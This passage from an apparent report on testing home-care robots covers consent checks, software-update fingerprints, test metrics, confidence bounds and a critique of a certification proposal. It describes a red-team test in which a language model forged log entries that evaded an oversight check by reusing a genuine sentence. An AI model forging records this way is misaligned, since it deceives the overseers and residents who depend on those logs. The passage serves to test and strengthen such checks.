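
The scheme has some weaknesses. The agent calculates its own fingerprint, which the other party cannot verify. A trivial change to a prompt counts as much as a new model. The paper also leaves open whether an agent may finish a task already under way.

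To keep the resident's list of questions short after an update, the manufacturer should run the household's test cases on the old and the new software and compare the decisions. If they all match and no skill has gained an ability, the robot can just tell the resident about the update. If the robot would now clear her plate sooner, it should ask her about that. It should also ask about any new ability, even if every old decision stays the same.

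The robot should calculate the fingerprint in its startup software, outside the planner, and should never install an update while it is touching someone. The Machinery Regulation already requires machines to identify the software they need to operate safely and to collect evidence of changes to installed software, so a manufacturer could build on those functions.

### A test plan for a home robot

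A log records how the robot behaved in situations that happened to arise. To find out how it behaves in difficult situations, testers have to create them, first in simulation, then with props and staff, and only then with volunteers who can stop the test.

| Measure | What to count | What makes the result look too good |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful permits | Forbidden actions that the system allows, as a share of forbidden actions and of all actions | Using only obvious cases |
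| Wrongful refusals | Permitted actions that it refuses, as a share of permitted actions | Counting a needless question as a success |
| Prompts per hour | Questions to each person per hour of robot work | Including hours when everyone is asleep |
| Time to stop | Time from the start of the word or gesture until the robot has safely let go | Leaving out the stops it missed |
| Violations over long tasks | Tasks of 50 or more steps with at least one violation | Checking every step but not the final state of the room |
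| Agreement afterwards | Actions that the affected person says were within what they meant | Asking in front of a relative or the manufacturer |

A tester needs all six because a robot can do well on one by doing badly on another. A robot that refuses everything never gives a wrongful permit, and one that asks about everything may avoid both kinds of error but exasperate the woman with constant questions. Qin and colleagues measured false rejections and intercepted actions in their simulation, but not people's later judgment.

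For the last measure, an independent interviewer could visit the woman in the evening. She should say what she had expected the robot to do that day before the interviewer tells her what it did. To check whether she is approving actions out of politeness, the interviewer can mix in a few hypothetical ones that almost anyone would reject, such as opening her bank letters. If she approves of those too, her other answers are weak evidence. If she objects to something the robot really did, the log should help show whether the record, a rule or a believed fact was wrong, or whether she has changed her mind. If the robot acted without her consent, her approval that evening doesn't supply it retroactively.

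### Choosing the test cases

Good cases come in pairs that differ by one fact, so that the robot should act in one and hold back in the other.

| Source of difficulty | The robot may go ahead | The robot should refuse, ask or stop |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous speech | She says "yes, fine" to the robot | She says "yes, fine" to the grandchild |
| Ambiguous speech | She says "throw out the ham" | The robot hears either "ham" or "jam" |
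| Visitors | The carer asks for her own bag | The carer asks for the woman's handbag |
| Visitors | The remote operator works while the woman is alone | A neighbor walks in during the session |
| Software updates | The new version carries cups more smoothly | The new version can also read the labels on medicines |

Someone who has not seen the rules should write the test's expected answers, preferably with residents. Otherwise the test may only show that the software follows its own rules, a weakness of several evaluations described in earlier sections. When a sentence has two reasonable meanings, the correct response is to ask which one the person meant.

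Testers should also settle the rules before they see the final test cases. Dai and colleagues report that, on 115 unaltered logs, their check raised 37 false alarms with the exceptions they had named beforehand, but only one after they added exceptions partly written after reading the logs. They then settled all the rules before testing 84 new logs and got no false alarms, which is much better evidence that the check avoids them.

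Some test cases should come from an attacker who knows the rules. Dai and colleagues gave a language model their rules and asked it to add false entries that the check would miss. The check caught every entry that used a newly written sentence, but it missed all 35 that reused a genuine one. After a one-line fix, it caught all 50 attempts in the next round. In a home, a similar attack would present a real "yes" from the day before as consent to today's clear-out.

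Testers should report results separately for each kind of case. Zhao describes a tool that looks for software agents with more privileges than their task needs. It scored 0.654 overall, on a scale from 0 to 1 where misses and false alarms both lower the score, but its scores on individual data sources ranged from 0.411 to 0.961. A robot could similarly do well on average but fail whenever a visitor is present. Testers should also compare the robot with one that always asks for consent, to see whether the more complicated software is worth having. In Zhao's test, a rule that flagged every agent scored 0.601 overall.

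### What a clean result proves

Suppose the robot commits no violation in 1,000 independent trials. If each trial has a probability p of a violation, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. The highest rate that is still compatible with it at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance equals 5%:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

The true rate could therefore still be about 0.3%. If the robot checks 400 actions a day, that is

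400 × 0.003 = 1.2 violations a day

If n trials produce no violations, the 95% upper limit on the violation rate is roughly 3/n. To show with the same confidence that the robot commits fewer than one violation in 30 days, when it makes about 12,000 checked actions, testers would need about 36,000 trials without a violation. A single violation in 1,000 trials raises the upper limit to about 0.47%, or 1.9 violations a day.

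The daily figure assumes that the trials resemble an ordinary day. If all 1,000 trials were forbidden requests and the planner proposes ten such requests a day, the limit is about 0.03 violations a day, or one a month.

The independence of the trials matters even more. Suppose the testers use 50 situations and repeat each one 20 times. If the software responds the same way every time, they have 50 independent trials, not 1,000. The upper limit on the violation rate is then 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or 5.8%, which would allow 23 violations a day. Testers therefore learn more from new rooms, objects, voices and people than from repetitions. Even if 20 volunteers are all satisfied, up to about 14% of similar people could object.

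### Independent certification and the ARC proposal

Manufacturers have an obvious interest in choosing easy cases. Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, propose that permission to operate depend on three layers of evidence:

1. A safety benchmark from Google DeepMind tests the AI model.
2. An independent body tests the complete robot and certifies its abilities, including whether it recognizes the limits of its authority and whether its stated reasons match its behavior.
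3. The site operator and a named responsible person authorize one robot to do one kind of task at one site.

Evidence from a care home would not count toward a permit for a private household. A robot that learns on site could be allowed less autonomy than one whose software is fixed. Physical assistance would require live supervision, so a robot that steadies the woman's elbow at home would probably need a remote operator watching, which creates another consent problem.

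In one example, a robot in a care home can be given more autonomy after at least 400 supervised hours with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours. Eide and Holt say that these thresholds have no empirical validation. Even with no interventions in 400 hours, the true rate could be as high as 0.75 per 100 hours at 95% confidence, three times the limit. Showing with the same confidence that the robot meets the limit would take about 1,200 hours without an intervention.

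The proposal offers little evidence that the scheme works. Its main empirical result is second-hand, from a benchmark in which AI models from 2025 violated physical safety constraints at least 30% of the time. The benchmark covered limits such as force and reach, not who may give whom medicine, yet Eide and Holt treat it as showing that models cannot recognize an unauthorized request for insulin. The scores in the healthcare case study are invented for illustration, and the certification layer still lacks a full method for building and scoring its tests.

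ARC also includes no check on whether the resident agrees. An unwanted touch that causes no injury might count only as a procedural deviation, the mildest kind of incident, unless the assessor regarded it as harm to a vulnerable person. A certifier could correct this by making continued authorization depend on whether residents agree afterwards, and by treating any touch that continues after a clear "stop" as grounds for suspension.
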